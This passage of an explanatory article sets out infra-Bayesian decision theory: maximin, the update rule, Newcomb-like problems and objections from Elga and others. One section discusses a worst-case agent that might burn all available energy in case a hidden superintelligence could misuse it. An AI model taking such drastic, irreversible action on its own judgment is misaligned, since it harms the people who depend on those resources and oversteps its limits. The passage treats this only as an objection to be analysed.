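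An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this if "better" and "worse" are separate hypotheses with prior weights, because it can then learn from the data which one to act on. If both are in a single credal set, it behaves like the planner. Kosoy's learning theory also measures success by regret relative to the best worst-case value under the true partial hypothesis. It therefore applies the worst case only to the uncertainty that the agent can't resolve by learning, and uses regret for the rest.

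Kosoy has pointed out that minimax regret reduces to maximin if the hypotheses may depend on the utility function. In the farmer's case, we subtract 1 from the wet column and 0.4 from the dry column, the best crop's value in each. The worst cases become −0.6 for cassava, −0.3 for maize and −0.4 for rice, so maximin on the new table selects maize.

### What the worst case guarantees

Kosoy defends maximin mainly because it guarantees a minimum. Like any lower expectation, V(π) is a lower bound on the true expected value as long as the credal set contains the true distribution. The best case gives only an upper bound, so a farmer who plants rice because it might be worth 1 gets nothing in a dry climate. A Hurwicz score isn't a lower bound either, since maize scores 0.46 in the table but yields 0.3 in a dry climate.

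The same reasoning applies to an agent that doesn't know which of its partial hypotheses is true. A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if an agent can bring its regret against each of them towards zero as it gives more weight to the distant future. Kosoy claims that if the true environment satisfies a hypothesis in a learnable class, the agent gets at least that hypothesis's maximin value in the long run. Whether a particular class is learnable has to be proved separately. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, guarantees for general environments were the main motivation for the theory.

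Under the earlier hypothesis that every even bit is 0, an agent that stakes one unit at even odds on each even bit, and bets on nothing else, is guaranteed an average gain of 0.5 per bit. A more specific hypothesis adds that each odd bit has at least a 60% chance of being 1, whatever came before. Betting on 1 at the odd positions then has an expected gain of at least 0.2 each time, which raises the guaranteed average to 0.6 per bit. If both hypotheses are true and the class is learnable, the agent gets at least 0.6 in the long run. If only the first is true, it still gets 0.5. The agent can therefore consider more specific hypotheses, provided it can find out that they are false without losing much.

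The guaranteed minimum expected value may be low, and the guarantee no longer holds if no hypothesis in the class is true. The class is also generally not learnable when an early mistake can do permanent damage.

### Strokes and meteors

A reader of the 2020 posts was suspicious of choosing policies by the worst case, because in the worst case the reader dies of a stroke in the next few seconds, and people don't plan their days around that possibility.

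Kosoy replied that the agent doesn't consider the worst case over everything, because it has a prior over many partial hypotheses. One of these can limit the chance of a stroke. If the limit is one in a million per day and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the possibility of a stroke today lowers the guaranteed value of any plan by at most a millionth. The agent learns this hypothesis from experience and plans accordingly. Kosoy says it assumes the worst only of what is "not only unknown but unknowable".

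Another commenter expected such an agent to treat pseudorandom numbers as the moves of a hostile superintelligence. Kosoy answered that, by definition, no efficient algorithm can tell a pseudorandom sequence from a random one. The sequence therefore looks like fair coin flips to an infra-Bayesian agent with limited computing power.

Hypotheses under which anything may happen don't affect the decision, just as the meteor in the earlier example didn't. The same would be true of a meteor that made everything permanently wonderful.

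However, some actions may still matter under such a hypothesis, such as the tearful goodbyes one commenter suggested. Suppose the meteor has a weight of 5%, and phoning one's parents raises the worst-case score under it from 0 to 0.1. The call then adds 0.005 to the total, so the agent makes it if doing so lowers the score under the ordinary hypothesis by less than about 0.0053, which seems reasonable. If the agent instead combined the two hypotheses in a Knightian union, the meteor would be the worst case for every plan, and the agent would spend all its time on goodbyes.

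### Destroying resources to limit the damage

A reader raised a more troubling objection. An agent that plans for the worst might burn all the energy it can find, in case a hidden superintelligence needs that energy to do harm.

Appel answered with a calculation. Give weight p to a normal world and 1 − p to a hostile one, where the possible damage grows with the energy available. Acting normally scores 1 in the normal world and 0 in the hostile one. Destroying energy scores y in the normal world and x in the hostile one. The totals are p for acting normally and py + (1 − p)x for destroying, so acting normally wins when

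p(1 − y) > (1 − p)x.

The left side is what the agent loses by destroying energy in a normal world, and the right side is what it gains in a hostile one, each weighted by the prior. If y = 0.2, x = 0.3 and p = 0.95, the two sides are 0.76 and 0.015, so the agent doesn't destroy energy. With the same scores, p would have to be below about 0.27 for the agent to destroy it.

This reply depends on the numbers. If y is close to 1, destruction loses almost no utility in the normal world, and the agent will do it. With p = 0.95 and x = 0.3, it accepts any loss below about 0.016. The loss can look small because the utility scale has to fit enormous disasters between 0 and 1. If everything at stake in the normal world amounts to 0.001 of the scale, p has to exceed about 0.997 before the agent acts normally. The reader noticed the resemblance to Pascal's mugging, where a tiny probability of a huge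 loss determines a decision, and suspected that the problem wasn't specific to infra-Bayesianism.

That is partly right, since a Bayesian who gave probability 1 − p to a real enemy would face the same inequality. But an infra-Bayesian agent can face it without believing in an enemy. If a hypothesis leaves open what happens to unused energy, its worst member is one in which the energy does harm. So 1 − p has to include the weight of every hypothesis that leaves this open, which could be much of the prior for an agent that understands little of its world.

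The reply fails completely if the agent has no weights. Under a Knightian union, acting normally is worth 0 and destroying is worth the smaller of x and y, so the agent destroys whenever both are positive. The same happens if one broad hypothesis contains both worlds.

Appel expected a real agent to find a better policy, which is to act normally and start burning energy only if things begin to go wrong. Such a policy would score nearly 1 in the normal world and still limit the damage in the hostile one, provided the agent gets some warning before the damage is done.

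### Does anything force the worst case?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the theory for the *Alignment Newsletter* and liked much of it, but he did not see why it has to use the worst case. None of the results in the original posts seemed to him to depend on risk aversion, and human risk aversion looks quite different from literal worst-case reasoning. He wondered whether it is enough to avoid a single average over everything, in which case many other rules might work. *Is infra-Bayesianism applicable to value learning* contains a similar complaint from a critic who expects actions with poorly understood effects to turn out worse than fully informed ones, but also expects some good luck along with the bad.

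Kosoy conceded that, for problems involving predictors, a best-case rule with suitable changes elsewhere would lead to the same choices. Her main answer was that best-case choice can't provide the guarantee that maximin does. She also cited an unpublished theorem. Suppose a designer lists requirements on a policy, each stricter than the one before, and wants the agent to meet the strictest it can. Under mild conditions, there is a partial hypothesis for which the maximin policy does this. If the theorem is right, maximin is less restrictive than it sounds, because a designer can express almost any demand for guaranteed performance through the choice of hypothesis.

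Shah then asked about a stream in which another agent chooses the odd bits and seems slightly more likely to choose 1. A cautious person might make a small bet on 1, but an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about those bits would never bet. Appel replied that the agent would also have a more informative hypothesis under which the odd bits are partly predictable. A good policy would bet occasionally and stop if it kept losing, so it would win if the pattern were real and lose little otherwise.

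Shah's doubt still holds in a weaker form. A designer can accept Knightian uncertainty without wanting a guaranteed minimum, but if they do want one, a worst-case rule is the natural way to get it.

### Is aversion to ambiguity irrational?

Many Bayesians object to any rule that produces the Ellsberg preferences, whatever its guarantees, because they accept the *sure-thing principle*, a close relative of the independence axiom. Under this principle, a choice between two acts may depend only on the states where the acts differ. Hill shows that people violate it if they would rather bet on an urn they know to be half black than on one whose mix they don't know, whichever colour wins.

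One answer is that the Bayesian standard leaves out how much evidence supports a probability. A Bayesian who has counted the balls in one urn and learned nothing about the other may still give black a probability of one half in both. The bets then have the same expected value, so the difference in evidence doesn't affect the choice. Hill reports that some defenders of ambiguity aversion think this failing outweighs any bad consequences of breaking the principle.

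Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, also rejects the demand for a single probability, but he argues that under severe uncertainty, rationality may only rule some options out, without picking a best one. This is awkward for maximin, which ranks every option. Unanimity is a rule closer to this view, and it ranks one act above another only if every distribution in the set agrees. In the farmer's table, rice is best in a wet climate and cassava in a dry one, with maize second in both, so unanimity leaves all three crops unranked, though the farmer must still plant something. Unanimity keeps the sure-thing principle but gives up the requirement that any two acts be comparable, while maximin keeps comparability and gives up the sure-thing principle. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines the two rules in one model with a single set of distributions, where unanimity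 determines which preferences are objectively rational and maximin determines which are subjectively rational.

Hill also argues that the credal set may mix up belief and taste. If the agent knows nothing about an urn, its credal set should allow any share of black balls from 0 to 1. Under maximin, it would then rather bet on black from an urn known to have one black ball in a hundred than on black from the unknown urn. Economists can avoid this by giving the agent a narrower set, say from 0.4 to 0.6. But they also prove that, for two agents with the same utility function, one is more averse to uncertainty exactly when its set contains the other's. The narrow set could therefore reflect either extra information or a greater tolerance for uncertainty, and the agent's choices can't reveal which.

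Kosoy reads a crisp set as a claim about the true distribution, which would keep belief separate from taste. But this reading makes the narrow set harder to defend, because an agent that knows nothing about the urn has no grounds for claiming that the share of black balls is between 0.4 and 0.6.

Hill describes choice over time as the main point of dispute between Bayesians and their critics. An agent that breaks the sure-thing principle may make a plan and then prefer to abandon it after an observation.

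## Updating without contradicting the earlier plan

If a Bayesian agent plans a response to every possible observation and then updates by Bayes' rule, it still wants to follow the plan. Its preferences are *dynamically consistent*, which means that if two plans differ only in what they prescribe after some observation, the agent ranks them the same way before and after it makes that observation. A maximin agent loses this property if it updates its credal set by applying Bayes' rule to each member separately. Kosoy and Appel designed the infra-Bayesian update rule to restore dynamic consistency.

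### A coin and two environments

In Kosoy and Appel's example, an agent sees how a fair coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the face that came up and 0 for naming the other. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

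If the coin lands tails, saying "tails" helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent should plan to say it. The agent still has to decide what to say if the coin lands heads.

| Plan | Expected value in COPY | Expected value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A maximin agent therefore plans to say "tails" every time. Suppose the coin lands heads. This had a probability of one half in both environments, so applying Bayes' rule to each leaves the agent as uncertain between them as before. Saying "heads" now earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent is indifferent, although it preferred "tails" when it made the plan.

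A reader of the 2020 posts proposed a small change that turns this indifference into a reversal: REVERSE HEADS pays 0.1 instead of 0 for saying "heads" after heads. Always saying "tails" still guarantees 0.5, while matching the coin guarantees only 0.3. But once the coin has landed heads, the worst case is 0.1 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so the agent abandons its plan and says "heads".

Kosoy and Appel consider only deterministic plans here, but the conflict remains if the agent can randomise. With the original payoffs, the best plan is to say "tails" three quarters of the time after seeing heads, which guarantees 0.625. An agent that has seen heads and updated each environment separately would say "tails" half the time, which guarantees only 0.5 when evaluated from the start.

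### Why the excluded branches matter

Updating each member separately also ignores how well each one predicted the observation. Suppose a credal set has two members, A, which gave the observation a probability of 0.5, and B, which gave it 0.01. Bayes' rule rescales each member so that its probabilities again add up to one, and the agent then treats A and B alike. An obvious repair is to skip the rescaling, so that what remains of A has a total weight of 0.5 and what remains of B has a total weight of 0.01.

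This repair backfires under the maximin rule. Suppose the agent can now choose act x, worth 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, or act y, worth 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B. With the smaller weights, x comes to 0.4 under A and 0.002 under B, and y comes to 0.1 under A and 0.008 under B. Both acts have their minimum under B, so the agent picks y, which does better under B, even though the evidence counts against B.

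B looks bad only because nearly all its expected value came from branches where the agent would have observed something else. Suppose the agent expected an average of 0.5 in those branches. They then contributed 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under A and 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 under B. Adding these amounts back makes x worth 0.65 under A and 0.497 under B, and y worth 0.35 under A and 0.503 under B, so the agent now picks x.

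The same correction works for the coin. The agent would have said "tails" after tails, and that branch contributed ½ × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent says "heads" after heads, the totals are 1 and 0.25, so the worst case is 0.25. If it says "tails", they are 0.5 and 0.75, so the worst case is 0.5. These worst cases are the same as in the original plan, so the agent again chooses "tails".

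### Infradistributions in full

An agent that updates this way needs a-measures (short for affine measures), because it has to store the value from the excluded branches. Each a-measure pairs a measure m, which gives each outcome ω a weight of zero or more, with a constant b, which is also zero or more and records that value. Its value for a payoff f is

m(f) + b, where m(f) = Σ m(ω) f(ω).

An infradistribution H is a set of such pairs, and the agent values a payoff at the smallest number that any of them gives:

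E_H(f) = min over (m, b) in H of m(f) + b.

Like a credal set, the set must be non-empty, closed and convex. It must also be *upper complete*, meaning that it contains every pair one could add without lowering the minimum for any payoff between 0 and 1. To state this condition neatly, Kosoy and Appel also admit signed measures, which may have negative weights as long as the constant is large enough to offset them. The *minimal points* of the set, those that are not another member plus something extra, must be ordinary a-measures. E_H must be uniformly continuous, and it must be normalised, meaning that sure payoffs of 0 and 1 keep their values.

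Upper completeness is what prevents two different infradistributions from sharing a functional. The minimal points alone determine every value.

For a credal set, the minimal points are the pairs (p, 0), where p is in the set. Kosoy's bettor, who values a payoff f at the smaller of 3f(0) and f(1), needs two measures, each paired with a constant of zero. One puts weight 3 on outcome 0, so it isn't a probability distribution, and the other puts weight 1 on outcome 1.

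### The update rule

Suppose the agent observes that the outcome lies in some set L. Let g(ω) be the payoff that the agent's plan would have earned at each outcome outside L. The rule first changes every a-measure as follows:

(m, b) → (m restricted to L, b + Σ m(ω) g(ω) over all ω outside L).

The measure loses its weight outside L, and the constant grows by the expected value that the lost weight carried. If the agent now considers an act that pays f on L, the new pair values it at

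Σ m(ω) f(ω) over ω in L, plus Σ m(ω) g(ω) over ω outside L, plus b.

This equals the value, under the old pair, of the whole plan of earning f on L and g elsewhere. The equality holds for every member, so it also holds for the minimum. The agent therefore ranks its acts after the observation as it ranked the corresponding plans before it, which is dynamic consistency.

The second step is to renormalise. Let *low* be the guaranteed value of a plan that earns 0 on L and g elsewhere, and *high* the guaranteed value of one that earns 1 on L and g elsewhere. The agent subtracts *low* from every constant, then divides every measure and constant by *high* − *low*. This shifts and rescales the value of every act equally, so the ranking stays the same.

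In the coin example, we can treat an outcome as an environment paired with a coin face. After heads, each environment has a weight of 0.5, with a constant of 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. So *low* is 0.25, *high* is 0.75, and their difference is 0.5. Renormalising gives both environments a weight of 1, with a constant of 0.5 for COPY and 0 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is now worth 0, the smaller of 1.5 under COPY and 0 under REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5, the smaller of 0.5 under COPY and 1 under REVERSE HEADS. Because COPY's constant is 0.5 higher, the agent mainly has to protect itself against REVERSE HEADS.

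If the agent has a single distribution p, this procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. The first step leaves p restricted to L, with a total weight of p(L), and some constant c from the other branches. Then *low* is c and *high* is c + p(L), so the agent subtracts c and divides by p(L). This leaves the ordinary conditional distribution with a constant of zero, and g cancels out. With several members, the constants generally differ, so no single subtraction can remove them all.

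The quantity *high* − *low* replaces the probability of the observation. Kosoy and Appel interpret it as how much is at stake for the agent once it has made the observation. When the agent has a prior over several partial hypotheses, it multiplies each prior weight by that hypothesis's *high* − *low* and rescales the results to add up to one. If two hypotheses start with equal weights and have stakes of 0.4 and 0.1, their new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If nothing the agent does can still improve the worst case under a hypothesis, that hypothesis has a stake of zero and drops out. If every hypothesis has a stake of zero, the update is undefined, just as Bayes' rule is undefined after an event of probability zero.

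Kosoy credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with an equivalent rule, published in 1993. They described beliefs as orderings of acts and did not use a-measures. Economists have since extended the approach, and *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* characterises dynamically consistent rules for several other models of ambiguity aversion. Kosoy has doubted that infra-Bayesianism needed a neat update rule, since good learning algorithms seem to matter more in practice.

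### What the agent has to know

A Bayesian can update using only the probability that each hypothesis assigned to the observation. An infra-Bayesian also needs g, which depends on its utility function and on its policy in branches that did not occur.

The right answer after heads depends on what the agent would have said after tails. Suppose the agent had planned, unwisely, to say "heads" after tails. That branch would have contributed 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "heads" would then total 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" would total 0 and 0.75. Saying "heads" now has the better worst case, 0.25 rather than 0.

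The update depends on the utility function in the same way, so two agents with the same prior and observations can end up with different infradistributions if they want different things. This is awkward for an agent that is also unsure of its utility function. The agent could avoid the requirement by setting g to zero, which gives the closest analogy to ordinary probability. But it would then choose as if it had never cared about the other branches, and in the coin example it would again be indifferent after heads.

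In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. Most reinforcement learning programs receive a reward at each step, but this agent needs a function that assigns a return to every complete history, including histories it has already ruled out. The computation is otherwise manageable in small problems, because the agent stores only the corners of its set of minimal points. The first step of the update is linear, so it never creates new corners.

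### When separate updating is right

Updating each distribution in the set separately isn't always a mistake. Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, trace the conflict to a difference between two games. Their agent has to guess a bit Y, which is 1 with probability 2/3, after seeing another bit X. It knows nothing about how X and Y are related. Before seeing X, its best plan is to guess 1 whatever X turns out to be, which guarantees a 2/3 chance of being right. Once it sees X and conditions every distribution on it, the probability that Y is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent then guesses at random, with only a 1/2 chance of being right. This happens whichever value X takes, so the agent knows in advance that it will change its mind.

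Grünwald and Halpern imagine a bookie who picks the distribution that is worst for the agent. If the bookie has to pick before X appears, the agent should follow its original plan. If the bookie can wait until X appears, the agent should condition each distribution on X separately. They see no real inconsistency, as long as the agent knows which game it is playing and sticks to the matching strategy.

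The same is true of the coin. If somebody could choose between COPY and REVERSE HEADS after seeing how the coin landed, always saying "tails" would guarantee only 0.25, made up of nothing from heads and half of 0.5 from tails. Matching the coin would guarantee the same amount, so the agent would be indifferent from the start, and its indifference after heads would not contradict its earlier preferences.

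A credal set is called *rectangular* if it already gives the bookie this freedom. In two-stage problems like these, that means the set contains every distribution that combines one member's probabilities for the observations with probabilities after each observation taken from any member, possibly a different one each time. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced the general condition. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if a set is rectangular, any decision rule that is optimal after separate conditioning was also optimal beforehand, whatever the agent's losses.

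An agent could therefore restore consistency by enlarging its credal set until it is rectangular, but this can discard knowledge. In the example with two bits, the enlarged set contains every distribution, so the agent no longer knows that Y equals 1 with probability 2/3. The infra-Bayesian rule lets the agent keep its original set.

An agent with Ellsberg preferences must sometimes either abandon its plans or let branches that are no longer possible affect its choices. Suppose an agent's choices after an observation always agree with its earlier plan and depend only on the branches that remain possible. Then its earlier ranking of two plans that differ only after that observation can't depend on what happens in the other branches. The sure-thing principle requires this, and Ellsberg preferences violate it. The infra-Bayesian agent lets branches ruled out by the observation affect its choices.

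### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that the trouble lies in the sets themselves. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers someone whose probability for rain tomorrow covers the whole range from 10% to 80%. A bookmaker offers two bets, one right after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

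The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming, and it learns nothing about the weather in between. Taking both bets earns $5 for certain. Elga concludes that no perfectly rational agent would turn down both. He then argues that every plausible rule for choosing with a range of probabilities either permits refusing both or has some other serious fault.

A maximin agent that looks at one bet at a time turns down both, because each has a negative expected value in its worst case. If rain has probability h, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25h dollars, which is −5 in the worst case, h = 0.8. Bet B has an expected value of 25h − 10 dollars, which is −7.5 in the worst case, h = 0.1.

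But an agent that plans ahead compares the worst cases of whole sequences. Taking both bets is worth 5, taking neither is worth 0, taking only A is worth −5, and taking only B is worth −7.5, so it takes both. It has no reason to change its mind halfway, because once it holds A, adding B raises its worst case from −5 to 5. If it had refused A, it would refuse B as well and end up with 0.

Elga's paper listed Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin rule among those that permit refusing both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, withdraws this claim and accepts that the rule escapes his argument. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more generally that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule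 for imprecise credences*, also finds a rule that gives the right answer for Elga's bets, but constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to avoid.

Even if the argument worked, it would have limited force against infra-Bayesianism. Elga considers only perfectly rational agents and explicitly sets aside those who lack a precise probability because their computing power is limited. Limited computing power is Kosoy's main reason for using credal sets. Elga adds in a footnote that his arguments do not count against Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory if it only describes how less than ideal agents should act.

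### Paying to stay ignorant

Elga notes a remaining problem in his erratum: the maximin rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) make this one of their main objections to theories that treat Ellsberg's choices as rational. They argue that such theories lead agents to avoid information and respond to irrelevant sunk costs, which most economists would consider absurd.

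The aversion to information comes from *dilation*, where every possible observation widens the agent's range of probabilities for something else. Grünwald and Halpern give an example from Walley. Somebody tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the agent gives the second a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads. After the agent sees the first toss land heads, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because the agent has no idea how likely the two tosses are to match. The same happens if the first toss lands tails.

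Dilation isn't unreasonable in itself, since the agent doesn't know how to use what it saw. Bradley also defends imprecise probabilities against the charge that dilation discredits them. Dilation becomes a problem when a maximin agent acts on the wider range. In Grünwald and Halpern's guessing problem, seeing X lowers the guaranteed chance of a correct guess from 2/3 to 1/2. An agent that expects to condition each distribution separately would therefore give up as much as a sixth of the prize to avoid seeing X.

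An infra-Bayesian agent has no reason to pay. Suppose it sees X = 0 and had planned to guess 1 after X = 1. If it also counts the branch where X = 1, guessing 1 now still guarantees a total of 2/3. Guessing 0 guarantees nothing, because X could be 0 exactly when Y is 1, and the agent would then always be wrong. So it guesses 1, as planned. More generally, an agent that keeps to its plans can always plan to ignore what it sees, so free information can't lower its guarantee unless someone else reacts to its looking.

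The objection about sunk costs is harder to answer. Suppose COPY had paid only 0.2, instead of 1, for correctly saying "tails" after tails. The tails branch would then have contributed 0.1 in COPY and still 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "heads" would guarantee 0.25 and saying "tails" only 0.1, so the infra-Bayesian agent would switch to "heads" because of a payment it can no longer receive, since the coin landed heads.

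Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object to what this literature calls "beliefs". The infra-Bayesian update gives their objection some support, because an updated infradistribution depends on what the agent wants and on what it would have done if events had gone differently. Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that the behaviour they find unreasonable results from basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. His logic seems right, given the conflict with the sure-thing principle. But a Bayesian who accepts that principle never has to make these trade-offs, and can count this as a reason to keep a single distribution.

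### Why defer to an earlier self?

The reader who proposed the payment of 0.1 asked the more basic question of why the agent's earlier preference for "tails" should be right and its present preference for "heads" wrong.

Kosoy replied that one can ask the same about Bayes' rule. A prior is subjective, so nothing obviously forces an agent's present opinions to follow from its past ones. But one can still ask how an agent would want its later selves to act if it could decide for them, and the answer is to follow a dynamically consistent update rule. Kosoy also gave a practical reason for consistency. Learning theory evaluates an agent's regret using its prior, so an algorithm designed for low regret should stay consistent with that prior.

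She allowed for an exception when the earlier self has grounds to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own. For example, an agent that runs computations and learns from the results may change its beliefs about the outside world in ways that the usual rule wouldn't produce. The rule applies again if the agent treats those results as observations.

Another commenter thought the requirement too strong for agents with limited resources, arguing that people often aren't dynamically consistent and that consistency may not be worth the effort if nobody can exploit the lapses. Kosoy answered that limited agents can still be consistent, though she expected practical algorithms to use simpler updates. She suspected that an agent could forget everything except its current state without losing much in environments where it can always return to any earlier state. Neither she nor Appel had a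 worked-out theory of approximate consistency.

A third commenter described a case where deferring to the earlier plan seems especially strange. An agent walks into an empty room and learns that it is in one of two worlds. In one, "heads" earns 1 and "tails" earns 0, and in the other the payoffs are swapped. The agent is indifferent and picks "heads". Then a voice explains that a fair coin landed heads, and that if it had landed tails, the agent would have faced the payoffs that COPY and REVERSE HEADS give after tails. This information doesn't change the choice in front of the agent, so should the agent reconsider?

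Appel thought the agent could have good reason to switch to "tails" in the empty room. He compared the case to counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about whether to pay a predictor that would have rewarded the agent if a coin had landed the other way. The difference is that here the agent learns about the coin late. Someone who would pay the predictor, because paying is part of the best plan from before the toss, has the same reason to switch.

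## Decisions that others predict

Some environments respond to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. Drivers anticipate how an autonomous car will behave, and users of a recommendation system adapt to what they expect from it. The extreme case is a predictor such as Omega, which works out what the agent will do and responds before the agent acts.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds 1 and an opaque box that holds either 10 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Omega has already predicted the choice, and it put 10 in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. Aryal and colleagues use these payoffs:

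| Choice | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 |
| Two-box | 11 | 1 |

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action only by its effects. It recommends two-boxing, because the agent can't change what is in the boxes and taking both always gets 1 more. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by the expected utility given that the agent takes it. It recommends one-boxing, because agents who one-box find the opaque box full.

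Plain Knightian uncertainty about the prediction leads to two-boxing. If either prediction is possible whatever the agent does, the worst case is 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing.

Learning from experience can fail in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action and come to prefer the action with the highest estimate. According to Aryal and colleagues' summary, such a learner can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, one whose actions are all optimal given that the agent follows that policy. It may never converge to the best policy.

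For example, suppose Omega knows how likely the learner is to choose each action, but not which one it will choose. If the learner one-boxes 90% of the time, the opaque box is full 90% of the time, whichever action the learner takes. One-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 10, so the learner shifts towards two-boxing. Omega then fills the box less often, and the learner ends up earning about 1 per round. One-boxing isn't ratifiable, because two-boxing would earn 11 when the box is full.

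### The Nirvana trick

An environment responds to the agent's actions but doesn't take the agent's policy as an input, so no single environment can describe Omega predicting what the agent will do. Kosoy and Appel instead write one environment for each possible prediction. In one, Omega has predicted one-boxing and the opaque box is full. In the other, Omega has predicted two-boxing and the opaque box is empty. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

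They then add a rule that an agent whose action contradicts the prediction goes to *Nirvana*, a state with infinite reward.

| Choice | Environment with "one-box" written in | Environment with "two-box" written in | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | Nirvana | 10 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | 1 | 1 |

Nirvana can never be the worst case, so environments in which the prediction is false never determine the minimum. One-boxing is worth 10 and two-boxing 1, so the agent one-boxes. Kosoy pointed out on AXRP that this is consistent with everything the agent sees, because with an accurate predictor it never observes a false prediction. An agent that chose by the best case would need the opposite rule, under which a false prediction leads to the worst possible outcome.

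Randomising could break the trick. If the agent tossed a private coin to decide, it would have a one-half chance of Nirvana under either prediction, so tossing the coin would have infinite value. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (Appel 2020), which works out the trick in detail, allows only deterministic policies. It also requires that for every policy, the agent's set contains at least one member with no chance of Nirvana. Otherwise the agent might pursue Nirvana, which never comes, and neglect everything else.

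The method also works for an imperfect predictor. Suppose Omega is right with probability a. We can keep one environment for each policy and let the error affect how Omega fills the box, so that a one-boxer finds it full with probability a and a two-boxer with probability 1 − a. One-boxing is then worth 10a, and two-boxing is worth 11(1 − a) + a = 11 − 10a. The two are equal when

10a = 11 − 10a, so a = 0.55.

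The agent one-boxes if Omega's accuracy is above this threshold and two-boxes if it is below. The software agent that Aryal and colleagues built switches at the same point. With the traditional prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is only 0.5005.

### The best policy from the start

Under *updateless decision theory* (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that is best as judged before it has observed anything, and then follows it. In Newcomb's problem, this gives the same answer as evidential decision theory. The two theories give different answers in *counterfactual mugging*, in which Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads.

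Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $100, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. Before the flip, however, the expected gain is ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 for an agent that pays and $0 for one that refuses. UDT therefore recommends paying.

The Nirvana trick gives the same result. If Omega has predicted payment, a policy of paying is worth $4,950. If Omega has predicted refusal, paying leads to Nirvana whenever the coin lands heads, which happens half the time. The worst case for paying is therefore $4,950, while the worst case for refusing is $0, which the agent gets when Omega correctly predicts refusal. So the agent plans to pay, and it still pays after seeing heads because its update rule is dynamically consistent.

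In *XOR blackmail*, evidential decision theory recommends paying a blackmailer even though refusing is the better policy. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict whether the owner will pay, sends a letter only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. The theory recommends paying because an owner who pays after getting the letter has no termites, but paying doesn't affect whether there are termites. A policy of paying costs 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and a policy of refusing costs $10,000.

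| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-boxes | One-boxes | One-boxes |
| XOR blackmail | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

Appel proves a general theorem about this agreement. For any set of environments that may depend on the agent's whole policy, there is a partial hypothesis whose maximin policies are exactly those with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set. If the set contains only one environment, these are the policies that UDT recommends.

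The theorem requires that changes to what the agent would do in the far future have little effect on the present. It covers a repeated Newcomb's problem in which Omega fills the box only if the agent will one-box for the next 100 rounds, but not one in which the agent must one-box for ever, because then a change of plan for round one million would affect the first round. The framework also assumes that the agent remembers its whole history, so in 2020 it didn't yet cover the absent-minded driver, a puzzle about someone who can't remember which exits they have passed.

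Appel admits that this analysis is cheating in a sense, because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis for each problem. A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (Larsen 2022) asked why one shouldn't simply combine Bayesianism with UDT. That combination works just as well if the agent is given a table of each policy's outcome. It is harder to use when the agent has to learn about the predictor for itself, because a Bayesian would need a hypothesis that describes the predictor exactly. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis specifies only that Omega's predictions come true, not how Omega works. On AXRP, Kosoy therefore focused on what an agent would learn if it faced the same problem repeatedly.

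### Infinite reward or the top reward for ever

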